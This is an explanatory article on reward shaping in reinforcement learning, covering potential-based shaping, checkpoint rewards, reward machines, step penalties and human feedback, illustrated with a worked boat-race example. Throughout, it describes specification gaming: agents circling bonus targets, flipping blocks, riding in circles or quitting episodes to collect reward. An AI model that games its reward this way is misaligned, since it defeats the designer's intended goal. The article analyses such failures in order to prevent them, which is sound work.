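# Shaping rewards with intermediate checkpoints and live human feedback in reinforcement learning

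## What problem do checkpoints and human feedback address?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error rather than by being shown the right moves. The program receives numerical scores as it tries moves, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that moves followed by higher scores become more likely. Engineers have used the method for board games, video games and robots, and more recently to refine large language models.

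Everything the program learns depends on that score, which can fail in two ways. The program can receive it so rarely that it has almost nothing to learn from, or the score can reward something the designer did not intend. Checkpoints and live human feedback are two remedies. A checkpoint is a defined point in a task at which the designer evaluates progress before the final result. With live feedback, a person watches the program train and judges its behaviour, stops it or takes over. Both remedies change what the program learns to pursue, so both can introduce new mistakes.

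### The basic terms

The *agent* is the learning program, and its *environment* is whatever it acts on. In a boat-racing game, the *state* at any moment would be the boat's position, heading and speed, and the positions of the other boats. The agent chooses an *action*, such as steering left. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a single number that can be positive, negative or zero. An *episode* is one complete run, from the start to a finish, a crash or a time limit. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each situation, and training changes this rule.

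The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Designers often apply *discounting*, which makes later rewards count for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on, while the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 10 at the hundredth step adds only about 3.7 to the return. If γ is 1, there is no discounting. An optimal policy has the highest expected return under the reward as the designer wrote it, and the algorithm has no access to what the designer meant.

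Reward is what an agent receives immediately, whereas a *value function* gives the return it can expect from each state onwards under a given policy. A boat ten metres short of the finish line may be receiving no reward, yet its state has a high value because the prize is close. The distinction matters because a designer can easily reward an agent for being in a state that is useful only for what comes after it.

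### Rewards that come too rarely

Suppose a boat earns a reward of 10 for crossing the finish line and nothing otherwise. An untrained agent steers roughly at random. Until it crosses the line by luck, every episode returns 0, whether the boat hits a wall in the first second or misses the line by a metre, so an algorithm that learns by comparing returns has no differences to learn from. If success took only ten correct choices in a row, with four actions to choose from each time, random steering would succeed about once in a million attempts. Even after a success, a single reward at the end of a hundred actions doesn't show which of them helped.

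*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of methods that adjust rewards during training, distinguishes several versions of this problem. A sparse reward appears only after a long sequence of actions, as when a robot is rewarded only once it has reached for an object, grasped it and put it in place. A delayed reward is hard to connect with the actions responsible for it. A coarse reward scores the whole run without identifying the good decisions inside it. All three give the learner too little information. The review also lists rewards that are imperfect proxies for the real objective. These pose a different problem, because a proxy can reward the learner at every step and still lead it away from that objective.

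According to *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025), many papers attribute a task's difficulty to sparse reward, but only a handful define the term, and fewer still justify why sparsity should be a problem. Whether it is a problem must depend partly on the agent. A reward given only at the finish line is sparse for a boat that steers at random but adequate for one that already finishes most of its races. Designers usually address sparse reward by adding a *shaping reward* to the *task reward* (the one meant to define the task) to guide the agent during training. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* also repeats the standard warning that a naive shaping reward can alter the task itself.

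### Rewards that describe the wrong goal

The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, describes an agent that the company trained on the game. Most people would take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal, so they included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

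The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It never needed to finish, and its score, the only measure the algorithm had, averaged 20 percent above that of human players. Researchers call this behaviour *reward hacking* or specification gaming, in which an agent earns high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. They have documented it in both simulated and deployed systems, according to *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026).

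There are two accounts of what went wrong. OpenAI treated the game's score, which served as the reward, as a misspecified goal. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, instead described the targets as a shaping reward, given on the way to the finish, that changed the optimal policy from racing to circling. A simulated bicycle had also circled for its progress reward in 1998. The two accounts are compatible, and which one fits depends on what one regards as the task. The second is more troubling for anyone who plans to use checkpoints, because on that reading a remedy for infrequent rewards produced a reward that described the wrong goal.

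Removing all intermediate rewards does not guarantee safety either. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. The flaw was in the description of the outcome itself. In the same post, they argue that such flaws matter more as algorithms improve, since a strong learner may discover an intricate exploit that a weak one would have missed. Better exploration helps with rare rewards, but it can therefore also make a badly described goal more dangerous.

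### The boat race in numbers

In a simplified boat race, the course takes 100 steps and finishing earns a reward of 10. Near the start, a loop of bonus targets earns the boat 1.5 for every 10 steps it spends there. An episode ends when the boat finishes, crashes or reaches 300 steps, and rewards are not discounted. The designer wants the boat to finish promptly.

| Behaviour | How the episode ends | Return |
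|---|---|---|
| Race straight to the finish | Finish at step 100 | 10 |
| Loop throughout | Time limit at step 300 | 30 × 1.5 = 45 |
| Loop for 200 steps, then race | Finish at step 300 | 20 × 1.5 + 10 = 40 |
| Crash at once | Crash | 0 |

Looping throughout earns far more than racing. A larger reward for finishing only partly fixes this. Once that reward exceeds 15, looping for 200 steps and then racing earns more than looping throughout, so an optimal boat does finish, but 200 steps late. Raising the reward further doesn't make it finish sooner. If the reward for finishing is P, racing at once returns P, while looping first returns P + 30, because crossing the line early cuts off the bonuses. Discounting with γ = 0.99 doesn't make racing the better choice either, since racing is worth about 3.7 and looping throughout about 13.6.

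Repetition causes this. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a paper on reward functions generated by language models, explains that bonuses given step after step can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending. A bonus given once for a milestone cannot accumulate, though it can still change which run scores best. In the race, for example, if the loop gave its 1.5 only once, the best plan would be to go round the loop once and then run the race, for a return of 11.5. The agent would still take the detour, but for 10 steps instead of 200.

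If the designer removes the targets, finishing the race is the only source of reward. Looping then returns 0, and racing is optimal. But crashing and drifting until the time limit also return 0, and an untrained boat is unlikely to do anything else, so the reward again gives it no signal to learn from.

Even a small reward for a useful intermediate step can do a lot of damage. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show this with a three-state example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. The agent spends long stretches in a common state with zero reward. From there it can move to an instrumental goal, where the reward is −1 per step. It can stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and leads back to the common state. Performance is the average reward per step.

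Suppose a designer gives a reward of M/20 for being at the instrumental goal, because it lies on the way to something good. If M is 100 and the average wait in the common state is 100 steps, a full circuit lasts 102 steps and earns 105 under the altered reward, or about 1 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step, so the optimal policy under the altered reward is to stay there forever. Under the true reward, that policy earns −1 at every step, which is the worst possible average.

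Marklund and colleagues formalize this in a theorem. They write the altered reward, up to rescaling and a constant, as a mixture (1 − β)r + βV, where r is the true reward, V is the value function of the optimal policy, and β is the degree to which the designer has confused the two. For any fixed β above zero, the worst outcome follows once M is large enough and the wait is long enough. The theorem covers only their three-state case, but they expect similar trouble wherever the agent can reach the highly rewarded states only rarely and can return at will to states that are only a means to them. The boat race comes close to that description because its finish gives a reward at most once per episode, while its targets keep reappearing.

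### Three ways to add supervision

OpenAI proposed several remedies for the circling boat. One was to train on demonstrations, since most people try to complete the course and an agent that imitates them would too. Another was human feedback, in which a person evaluates the quality of episodes or even shares control with the agent as it plays. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling, but reported no experiment to test this. The last proposal was to train on many similar games and infer from them a "common sense" reward that favours finishing. Clark and Amodei acknowledged that an agent trained this way might learn the wrong lesson. If it had played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road, it might wrongly conclude that leaving the road matters little even when the stakes are high.

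Human judgement can also confuse means with ends, because people often choose something for what they expect to follow from it. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, a common method of learning a reward from their choices recovers the value function instead of the reward. In the three-state case, this produces the same parked agent.

These remedies enter the training process at different points, which greatly affects what can go wrong. Bahrpeyma sorts methods by their relation to the task reward, using classes defined in the review rather than standard terms in the field. Bahrpeyma designed the classes for methods that change during training, but three of them apply equally well to fixed methods.

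A designer can add a shaping reward to the task reward. The agent then trains on the sum, but the designer still judges it by the task reward alone. In the boat race, the shaping reward might be a small reward at each buoy on the course. Bahrpeyma uses the term "reward shaping" only for this arrangement, and the standard proofs that an extra reward can leave the optimal policy unchanged apply directly only to it.

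A designer can instead replace the original reward with a substitute, such as a model that predicts how people would rate the agent's behaviour. For the boat, this would remove the 45 points for looping along with the rest of the game's scoring. What the agent learned would then depend on how well the substitute scored its behaviour, including behaviour that no rater had thought about.

The remaining option is to act on the agent's behaviour directly and leave the reward alone. For example, a person might take the wheel whenever the boat turns towards the lagoon. Bahrpeyma's class also includes methods that alter the training update or the choice of tasks on which the agent practises. None of these methods changes the returns in the table. Looping would still earn a return of 45, and only the person would keep the boat from collecting it. If that person left while training continued, nothing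 in the reward would discourage looping.

Bahrpeyma includes one more class, for methods that spread an existing return over the steps of an episode or rescore an episode as if its actual outcome had been the intended one. These methods rework information the agent already has, so they matter less when the aim is to add new supervision.

A person can contribute by any of the three routes. In *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) list what people do while an agent learns: they judge its behaviour, advise it on actions, state preferences, give demonstrations and forbid certain actions. They also point out that people are involved well before that, since somebody has to write the reward function. The form of a contribution does not determine which route it takes. If a spectator presses a button marked "bad" as the boat swings into the lagoon, the designer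 can subtract a point from the score, use the press as an example for training a substitute reward, or make that turn less likely without changing the reward.

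## How do checkpoint rewards work, and when do they leave the goal unchanged?

The standard example of a progress reward going wrong comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and steer it to a goal at the same time. The agent received a reward for driving towards the goal but no punishment for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected rewards while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading back.

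The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate the problem with a short row of states. Every step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for each step toward the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so going forward and back again gives a net reward of 1. With no discounting and no time limit, an agent that repeats this for long enough collects more reward than it could by reaching the goal.

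The designer can fix this by subtracting 3 for each step back. A forward step still earns a reward of 2, but a backward step now earns −4, so the round trip totals −2, as it did before the designer added anything. The agent still gets an immediate hint about which way to go, but it can no longer gain reward by stepping back and forth.

### Paying for changes in a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to every state s. When the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, it receives the task reward plus a shaping reward:

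F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, the potentials along the row are 0, 3, 6 and 9, so each step forward adds 3 to the reward and each step back subtracts 3. The potential could also be the negative of the distance to a goal, or the number of checkpoints the agent has passed. The shaping reward is the discounted change in potential, not the potential itself.

That distinction also applies to the three-state example of Marklund and colleagues, in which a designer rewarded the agent for being in a useful state and the agent stayed there. If the designer had instead rewarded the agent for entering that state and subtracted the same amount when it left, staying there would have earned nothing extra.

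The discount factor γ appears in the formula because the agent reaches s′ one step later, when rewards count for slightly less. As a result, an agent can receive positive shaping rewards for standing still. If γ is 0.99 and a state has a potential of −10, an agent that stays there receives 0.99 × (−10) + 10, or 0.1, at every step. This gives it no advantage over an agent that leaves and wanders among other states forever, because the discounted sum of the shaping rewards is exactly 10 for both. Bahrpeyma makes the general point that individual steps around a cycle can have positive shaping rewards, but no policy can gain an advantage over another by looping.

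### Why the best policy stays the best

The proof takes only a few lines, and Klassen sets it out. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

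Here E means the average over the states that might follow, r is the task reward, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, also add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again. Since Φ(s′) does not depend on which action the agent takes next, the subtracted copy can move inside the maximum:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

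The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the shaping reward F. If we write Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), the equation becomes:

Q̂(s, a) = E[ r + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the problem with shaping. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, it has only one solution, so Q̂ gives the optimal action values of the shaped problem. They differ from the original values by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a given state. The best action before shaping is therefore still the best afterwards, and tied actions stay tied.

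Klassen adds that the same identity holds for every policy, not only the optimal one. Shaping lowers the value of each policy in state s by Φ(s), so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the task reward. This matters because training rarely finds an exact optimum.

The proof doesn't require the potential to be sensible. A designer could assign its values at random and the optimal policy would stay the same, although the agent might take much longer to find it. The potential can even change during training if the designer pairs the old and new values correctly.

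### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, any change to the reward that is not potential-based may produce a suboptimal policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. In the undiscounted case, the intuition is that shaping rewards should add up to zero along any route that returns to its starting state (Brown University lecture slides, 2024).

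Suppose a shaping rule adds a net reward of 1 each time the agent completes a circuit. The rule does no harm in an environment where the task reward subtracts 5 for the same circuit, but where it subtracts only 0.5, the agent gains 0.5 on every lap and, given unlimited time, has no reason to do anything else. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face can't rule this out. Bahrpeyma therefore reads the result as applying to guarantees across all possible dynamics. In a particular environment, other shaping rewards can be safe.

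Researchers have since used extra assumptions to widen the class of safe bonuses. Generalized Reward Matching, a method Bahrpeyma reviews, lets designers of episodic tasks add bonuses that depend on the agent's whole history, as long as they subtract every bonus by the end of the episode and no bonus depends on the agent's future actions. Another method, published in 2025, drops the restriction to episodes and uses the agent's own value estimates to correct the bonus during training. Its guarantee depends on training settling on stable policies, which is harder to check than the form of a reward.

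### What happens when an episode ends

Potential-based shaping needs one further precaution when the environment stops. Add up the discounted shaping rewards over an episode of N steps, and nearly everything cancels, because each state's potential enters once with a plus sign on arrival and once with a minus sign on departure. Only the two ends are left:

total shaping = γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

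The agent does not choose the first state, so that state's potential cannot favour one policy over another. But the agent does influence the final state, so the final state's potential can change which policy is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The wrong ending earns a task reward of 0 and the right one earns 100, but the designer has given the wrong ending a potential of 1,000 and the right one a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1000γ for the wrong ending and 100 + 10γ for the right one. The agent therefore prefers the wrong ending whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1, which includes almost every discount factor in use.

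Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. The last step then takes back any shaping reward the agent has accumulated by moving to higher potentials, or makes up for what it has lost by moving to lower ones. Cancelling only the last step's shaping reward wouldn't work, because a designer could have placed the same misleading potentials one step earlier. The rule applies to time limits as well as to goals and crashes, so a state with a potential of 9 in the middle of one episode must count as zero if another episode reaches its time limit there. In Klassen's bicycle example, the goal can keep its potential of 9 without causing a problem only because every episode ends at the same goal and there is no discounting.

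Bahrpeyma points out that when a neural network learns the potential from data, nothing in the learning makes it assign zero to final states. The designer has to impose this condition, which is easy to overlook.

### How much faster does the agent learn?

The theorem guarantees that shaping will not change which policy is best, but not that the agent will find that policy sooner. Ng and colleagues tested learning speed in grid worlds, where an agent moves from square to square. In the first experiment, as Klassen describes it, the agent started in one corner and had to reach the opposite one. Each step gave a reward of −1, and an attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. An agent heading for the goal would make about 0.8 squares of progress per step, so they set the potential to the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. They also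 tried half that value.

The second experiment is closer to a task with checkpoints. The agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was

Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of subgoals the agent has completed and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal. The 5 counts the four flags and the goal itself, and the 0.5 assumes that the agent is typically halfway to its next subgoal. If t were 100, the potential would start at −90 and rise to −70, −50, −30 and −10 as the agent picked up the flags. Without discounting, each flag then pays 20, and moves between flags pay nothing. Ng and colleagues also tested a more finely tuned estimate.

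Shaping sped up learning in these experiments, but they were favourable cases because the designers knew the layout and could estimate the remaining distance well. The closer the potential Φ is to the true optimal value of each state, the less the agent has left to learn. If Φ equals that value exactly, the optimal value of every state in the shaped problem is zero, and the agent can pick the best action by comparing expected immediate rewards. A designer who knew those values would have little need to train an agent, so the practical question is how accurate an approximation has to be.

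Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains the speed-up through the reward horizon, his term for the delay between taking an action and being able to estimate its value accurately. When the goal is a hundred steps away and no reward comes before it, the horizon is long. Adding a reward equal to the gain in true value from one state to the next shortens it to a single step. Laud tested the idea in a grid world with random outcomes and on a simulated walking mechanism, and learning was faster where the horizon was shorter.

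Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent trained with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial value estimates include the potential. For many common ways of choosing actions, the two agents behave indistinguishably. The potential therefore acts as a set of initial guesses that experience later corrects. Bahrpeyma cautions against extending the equivalence without qualification to neural networks, where changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

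Potential-based shaping adds the same constant to the return of every complete episode from a given start, as long as final states have zero potential, so an algorithm that only compares total returns learns nothing new from it. Algorithms that update their estimates at each step can benefit because they can use a reward at the first flag before the episode ends.

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues got mixed results on a more complicated system, a simulated humanoid robot learning to run. One version directly rewarded an upright body, a suitable height and well-behaved joints, a second rewarded improvements in these through a potential, and a third did neither. The potential-based version learned only marginally faster, but it was much less sensitive to changes in the size of the shaping rewards, which made it easier to tune.

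Jeon and colleagues also departed from the theorem. They found that training became unstable when they used γ in the shaping formula, so they set it to 1 there while keeping a discount factor of 0.99 in the rest of the algorithm. Discounting could cause trouble because it can penalize small improvements. An agent that improves its potential from 10 to 10.05, for example, receives 0.99 × 10.05 − 10, or about −0.05. In theory this effect cancels out over the whole run, but an imperfect learner may respond to the penalty first. Their change made training faster and more stable but gave up the theorem's strict guarantee.

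According to Bahrpeyma, Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that adding a constant to the potential measurably improved shaping with deep neural networks. In theory, the constant should make no difference.

### Checkpoints chosen by people

The checkpoints in the flags experiment were part of the task, but in many other tasks somebody has to choose them. Few people could say that a robot's current position deserves a potential of −30, and steering the robot through the task may be just as hard. Naming a few states that a good run would pass through, such as the doorway between two rooms, is much easier. Researchers have therefore collected ordered subgoals from people and extended potential-based shaping to use them to set the potentials.

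The potential-based form is particularly useful here because people make mistakes when they list subgoals. Suppose someone lists a room that is not on the shortest route. If the agent received a permanent bonus for visiting it, the detour could become part of the optimal policy. With a potential over completed subgoals, the agent loses that bonus by the end of the episode. The mistake may slow training, because the agent initially spends time in the wrong room, but it doesn't change which policy is optimal.

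### Why a checkpoint needs a memory

Rewarding an agent only once for passing a point requires more information than the agent's position. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses a small boat-race world in which this kind of reward goes wrong. The boat race comes from AI Safety Gridworlds, a test suite published in 2017, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) also uses it to test agents built on language models.

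The boat moves on a five-by-five grid, where four arrow tiles mark the clockwise direction around a track. The agent loses 1 point for every move and earns 3 for entering an arrow tile from the correct side. It can therefore step onto a tile for a net gain of 2, step back off, losing 1, and repeat, gaining 1 point every two moves. Meanwhile, a separate score, hidden from the agent, records no progress around the track. An agent trained on the arrow rewards alone learns to do this. The researchers wanted to start their experiment with well-behaved boats, so they trained them on the hidden score instead.

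The environment doesn't record which tiles the boat has already passed. A potential based on the boat's position wouldn't help much, because a boat that completes a lap is back where it started, with the same potential. To reward a lap, or to reward a tile only once, the designer has to add a memory of the tiles the boat has passed.

The reason is that most reinforcement-learning algorithms assume the *Markov property*, which means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A once-only checkpoint violates this assumption if the agent sees only its position, because crossing the same line in the same way earns 3 the first time and 0 the second, and the agent can't tell the two crossings apart. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) observes that people naturally describe many tasks as a sequence of milestones with their own rewards, and argues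 that such history-dependent tasks may be the norm.

A *reward machine*, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, supplies the missing memory. It runs alongside the environment and tracks which stage of the task the agent has reached. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) formally defines it as a finite set of machine states, a starting state, a rule for moving between states and a rule for giving rewards. Both rules depend on the current machine state and on events that a detector has just reported, such as "the boat crossed gate 2". *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses mail delivery as an example. The agent earns nothing in the first stage, and picking up the mail moves the machine to the second stage, where reaching the office can earn a reward.

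For a race with four gates that the boat must pass in order, the machine needs five stages, one for each number of gates passed from zero to four. Crossing gate 1 in the first stage earns a reward of 3 and moves the machine to the second stage. Crossing it again earns nothing, because only gate 2 is rewarded in that stage. If the boat could take the gates in any order, the machine would need 16 stages, one for each possible combination of gates passed.

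The agent must also observe the machine's stage. Position and stage together restore the Markov property, so standard algorithms work again. Events must be detected accurately, because if a crossing is missed, the machine stays in the stage for a gate that the boat has already passed. Ordinary reward machines also assume that the same event in the same stage always gives the same reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to noisy rewards, such as those from a checkpoint that uses an unreliable sensor to measure how well the agent did.

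Even a bonus given only once can change which policy is best, so memory alone does not keep the goal unchanged. The designer can keep the guarantee by defining a potential over the machine's stages. *Reward Machines* (2020) does this automatically, using a standard planning calculation on the machine to value each stage by the rewards ahead of it. The calculation ignores where the agent is in the environment, so it works only for simple machines. Because each stage's potential is fixed, the ordinary theorem applies to the combination of position and stage.

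### Four gates in the boat race

The simplified boat race shows the difference between a once-only reward and a potential. Its rules are the same as before, with a reward of 10 for finishing and a loop of bonus targets near the start, but the course now has four gates beyond the loop.

In one version, a reward machine gives a reward of 3 the first time the boat passes each gate. In the other, the potential is −3 times the number of gates the boat has not yet passed, so it starts at −12. The designer sets this potential to zero when the episode ends.

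| Behaviour | Game's own reward | With once-only gates | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race straight to the finish | 10 | 22 | 22 |
| Loop throughout | 45 | 45 | 57 |
| Loop for 200 steps, then race | 40 | 52 | 52 |
| Crash at once | 0 | 0 | 12 |

A boat that races receives 3 at each gate and 10 at the finish under both versions. The versions differ when a boat stops short. A looping boat passes no gates, but when time runs out its potential rises from −12 to zero, so it receives 12. A boat that crashes also receives 12. Because the potential adds 12 to all four returns, their ranking doesn't change, and looping throughout still has the highest return.

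With once-only gates, looping and then racing now earns 52, compared with 45 for looping throughout, so an optimal boat finishes the course. Any gate reward above 1.25 would have this effect. But the boat still loops for 200 steps first. Larger gate rewards don't make it finish sooner, just as a larger finishing prize didn't, because a boat that finishes late still collects them.

Early in training, the once-only gates are also more informative than the potential because they give partial credit, but that credit is why the theorem doesn't cover them. A boat that passes two gates and then crashes earns 6 from the once-only gates, while one that crashes at the start earns nothing. Even an algorithm that compares only total returns can learn from that difference. Under the potential, both boats end with 12.

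Checkpoint rewards are not always harmful, even when they are not potential-based. If the designer removes the targets, a boat can collect at most 12 from the gates and can earn more only by finishing as well, so the gates leave the best result unchanged. This conclusion depends on the designer being right that the course contains no other source of reward, which is the kind of extra knowledge the converse theorem allows for.

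Whether the theorem can help with the original boat race depends on how one explains the failure. If the task is to finish and the targets were meant as guidance, the designer can put the targets into potential form, and circling them will no longer gain reward, as with the bicycle. If the game's score is itself the task reward, as in OpenAI's account, potential-based shaping will preserve the looping, because it leaves the optimal policy for the task reward unchanged even when the designer chose that reward badly.

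Correcting a wrong task reward therefore requires changing some returns more than others, which potential-based shaping cannot do. The designer might remove the reward for the targets or add a penalty for each step, which would reduce the late boat's return more than the prompt one's. Either change could make racing the best policy, but neither is guaranteed to work in general, and a penalty of the wrong size can create a new wrong goal.

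## What does a penalty for stalling do?

With once-only gates, an optimal boat still circles the targets for 200 steps before it races, because delay doesn't reduce its reward. Designers can discourage delay in several ways. A *step cost* subtracts a fixed amount from the reward at every step, whatever the agent is doing. A *stalling penalty* applies only after the agent has gone too long without progress, such as passing a new gate. A *time limit* ends the episode after a set number of steps, so a slow agent misses the rewards it hasn't reached. With *early stopping*, the training program ends an episode before its limit if the run looks unproductive, and starts a new one.

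An agent can respond to time pressure by working faster. If it can end the episode itself, it can also respond by giving up.

### When it pays to keep trying

A penalty for each step works well in a grid world where the agent can end the episode only by reaching the goal, because the shortest route gives the smallest total penalty. It causes problems when the agent can end the episode another way, such as by crashing a boat, because that also stops the penalties.

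Suppose an agent has T steps to go and a probability q of succeeding if it continues. Success earns R, failure costs p, and each step costs c. Giving up counts as failure but saves the remaining step costs. Without discounting, the expected returns are:

continue: qR − (1 − q)p − cT

give up: −p

The agent therefore does better by continuing only if

q(R + p) > cT

With a success reward of 10, a failure penalty of 1 and 50 steps to go, a step penalty of 0.1 means the agent should continue only if its chance of success, q, is above 0.45. A step penalty of 0.01 lowers that threshold to 0.045. An agent that succeeds in one attempt out of five should therefore give up under the larger penalty and keep trying under the smaller one. This matters most early in training, when the agent is bad at almost everything. If it learns to quit then, it gets little further practice and its chance of success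 stays low.

A larger failure penalty makes the agent more persistent, but only because quitting counts as failure here. If quitting carried no failure penalty, the condition would become q(R + p) > cT + p, and with a step penalty of 0.1, the threshold for q would rise from 0.45 to 0.55. Raising the failure penalty to 10 would then raise the threshold to 0.75. If the agent has no way to end the episode, an idle agent receives the same step penalties as one that tries, so those penalties give it no reason to stop trying.

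### Rewards that are always negative or always positive

Agents can learn to quit even when nobody has written a step cost. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes how this happens in adversarial imitation learning, where a classifier learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns more reward the more its actions look like the expert's. If D is the classifier's estimated probability that an action came from the expert, common rewards include −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive.

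Both formulas rank actions in the same order, but they create opposite incentives for when to end the episode. The algorithms implicitly assign zero reward to all the time after an episode ends. If every step gives a positive reward, ending the episode means giving up further reward, so the agent gains by prolonging it. If every step gives a negative reward, zero is better than continuing, so the agent gains by ending the episode as soon as it can.

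In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert moves from one state to a second and then to the goal. Under the positive formula, the first move earns about 0.3 and the last about 0.477, while moving back from the second state to the first earns almost nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, copying the expert returns about 0.77. Going back once and repeating the first move before reaching the goal returns about 1.06, although the expert never went back.

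They also tested how well an agent could do with a positive reward that wasn't learned. On a simulated one-legged robot that has to stay upright, they fixed the classifier's output at 0.5 for every action, so each step earned the same positive reward. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score, and did better than one trained to copy the demonstrations directly. But on robot-arm tasks where speed mattered, an agent trained with the positive formula failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. Good results on tasks like staying upright may therefore be weak evidence that the learned reward is good.

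The remedy is to also learn a reward for the period after the episode, so that ending the episode is no longer worth zero by default. With this change, the agent learned the robot-arm tasks.

Potential-based shaping shows how to make a step penalty neutral. Suppose the designer gives every nonterminal state the same potential k. Each step before the last then has a shaping reward of γk − k, which is a constant penalty. The potential must be zero when the episode ends, so the last step has a penalty of k. For a step penalty of 0.2 and a γ of 0.99, k is 20. This final penalty offsets the step penalties the agent avoids by ending the episode early, so it gains nothing by quitting or hurrying. Without the final penalty, a step penalty encourages speed only because ending the episode avoids further penalties, which is also why it can encourage giving up.

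### The boat race with a price on time

In the boat race, suppose a boat that races straight to the finish passes the four gates at steps 20, 40, 60 and 80. The bonus targets are still there, and finishing still earns 10. The table compares a penalty of 0.2 on every step, the same penalty combined with once-only gate rewards of 3, and a stalling penalty without gate rewards. The stalling penalty subtracts 0.2 for each step after the first 30 since the boat last passed a new gate, or since the start if it hasn't passed one.

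| Behaviour | Step cost | Step cost with gate rewards | Stalling penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race straight to the finish | −10 | 2 | 10 |
| Loop throughout | −15 | −15 | −9 |
| Loop for 200 steps, then race | −20 | −8 | 2 |
| Crash at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the step penalty alone, racing beats looping, but crashing beats both. Changing the size of the penalty doesn't help, because racing is better than looping throughout only if the penalty is above 0.175, and better than crashing only if it is below 0.1.

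Gate rewards solve this by adding 12 to the return for racing and nothing to the return for looping or crashing at once. Any step cost between 0.15 and 0.22 then makes racing the best policy. The designer could instead replace the gate rewards with a crash penalty of more than 10, but a penalty of 12, for example, works only for a boat that is already reliable. If a failed run also takes 100 steps, the continuation condition becomes 22q > 20, so q has to exceed 0.91, and a boat that finishes nine races out of ten would still do better by crashing at once.

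The stalling penalty does not apply to a boat that keeps passing gates, so racing keeps its full return of 10 and is now the best of the four behaviours in the table. However, a boat can go round the loop once, collect 1.5 and still reach the first gate at step 30, just inside the allowance, for a return of 11.5. A second lap would lower the return to 11, because the boat would be penalised for ten late steps. Cutting the allowance to 20 steps would remove the gain from the first lap too, but it would also penalise a boat that raced without looping and reached a gate slightly late.

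A boat that can't yet reach the first gate also has an incentive to quit. It can loop for 30 steps, collect a reward of 4.5 and crash before the penalty starts. Instead of penalizing the lack of progress, the designer could use it as a signal to ask a person for help.

Like a once-only gate, a stalling penalty requires a record of the gates already passed. The agent also has to observe how long ago it passed the last new one. Only new gates must reset the clock, since otherwise the boat could avoid the penalty by crossing the same gate repeatedly.

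### Time limits and an invisible clock

Shortening the boat race's time limit doesn't by itself make racing the best policy. If the limit falls from 300 steps to 100, which is just enough to finish, racing returns 10 and looping returns 15. With gate rewards, racing returns 22 and becomes the best policy. But if the designer allows 110 steps, the best policy uses the 10 spare steps to go round the loop once before racing, for a return of 23.5.

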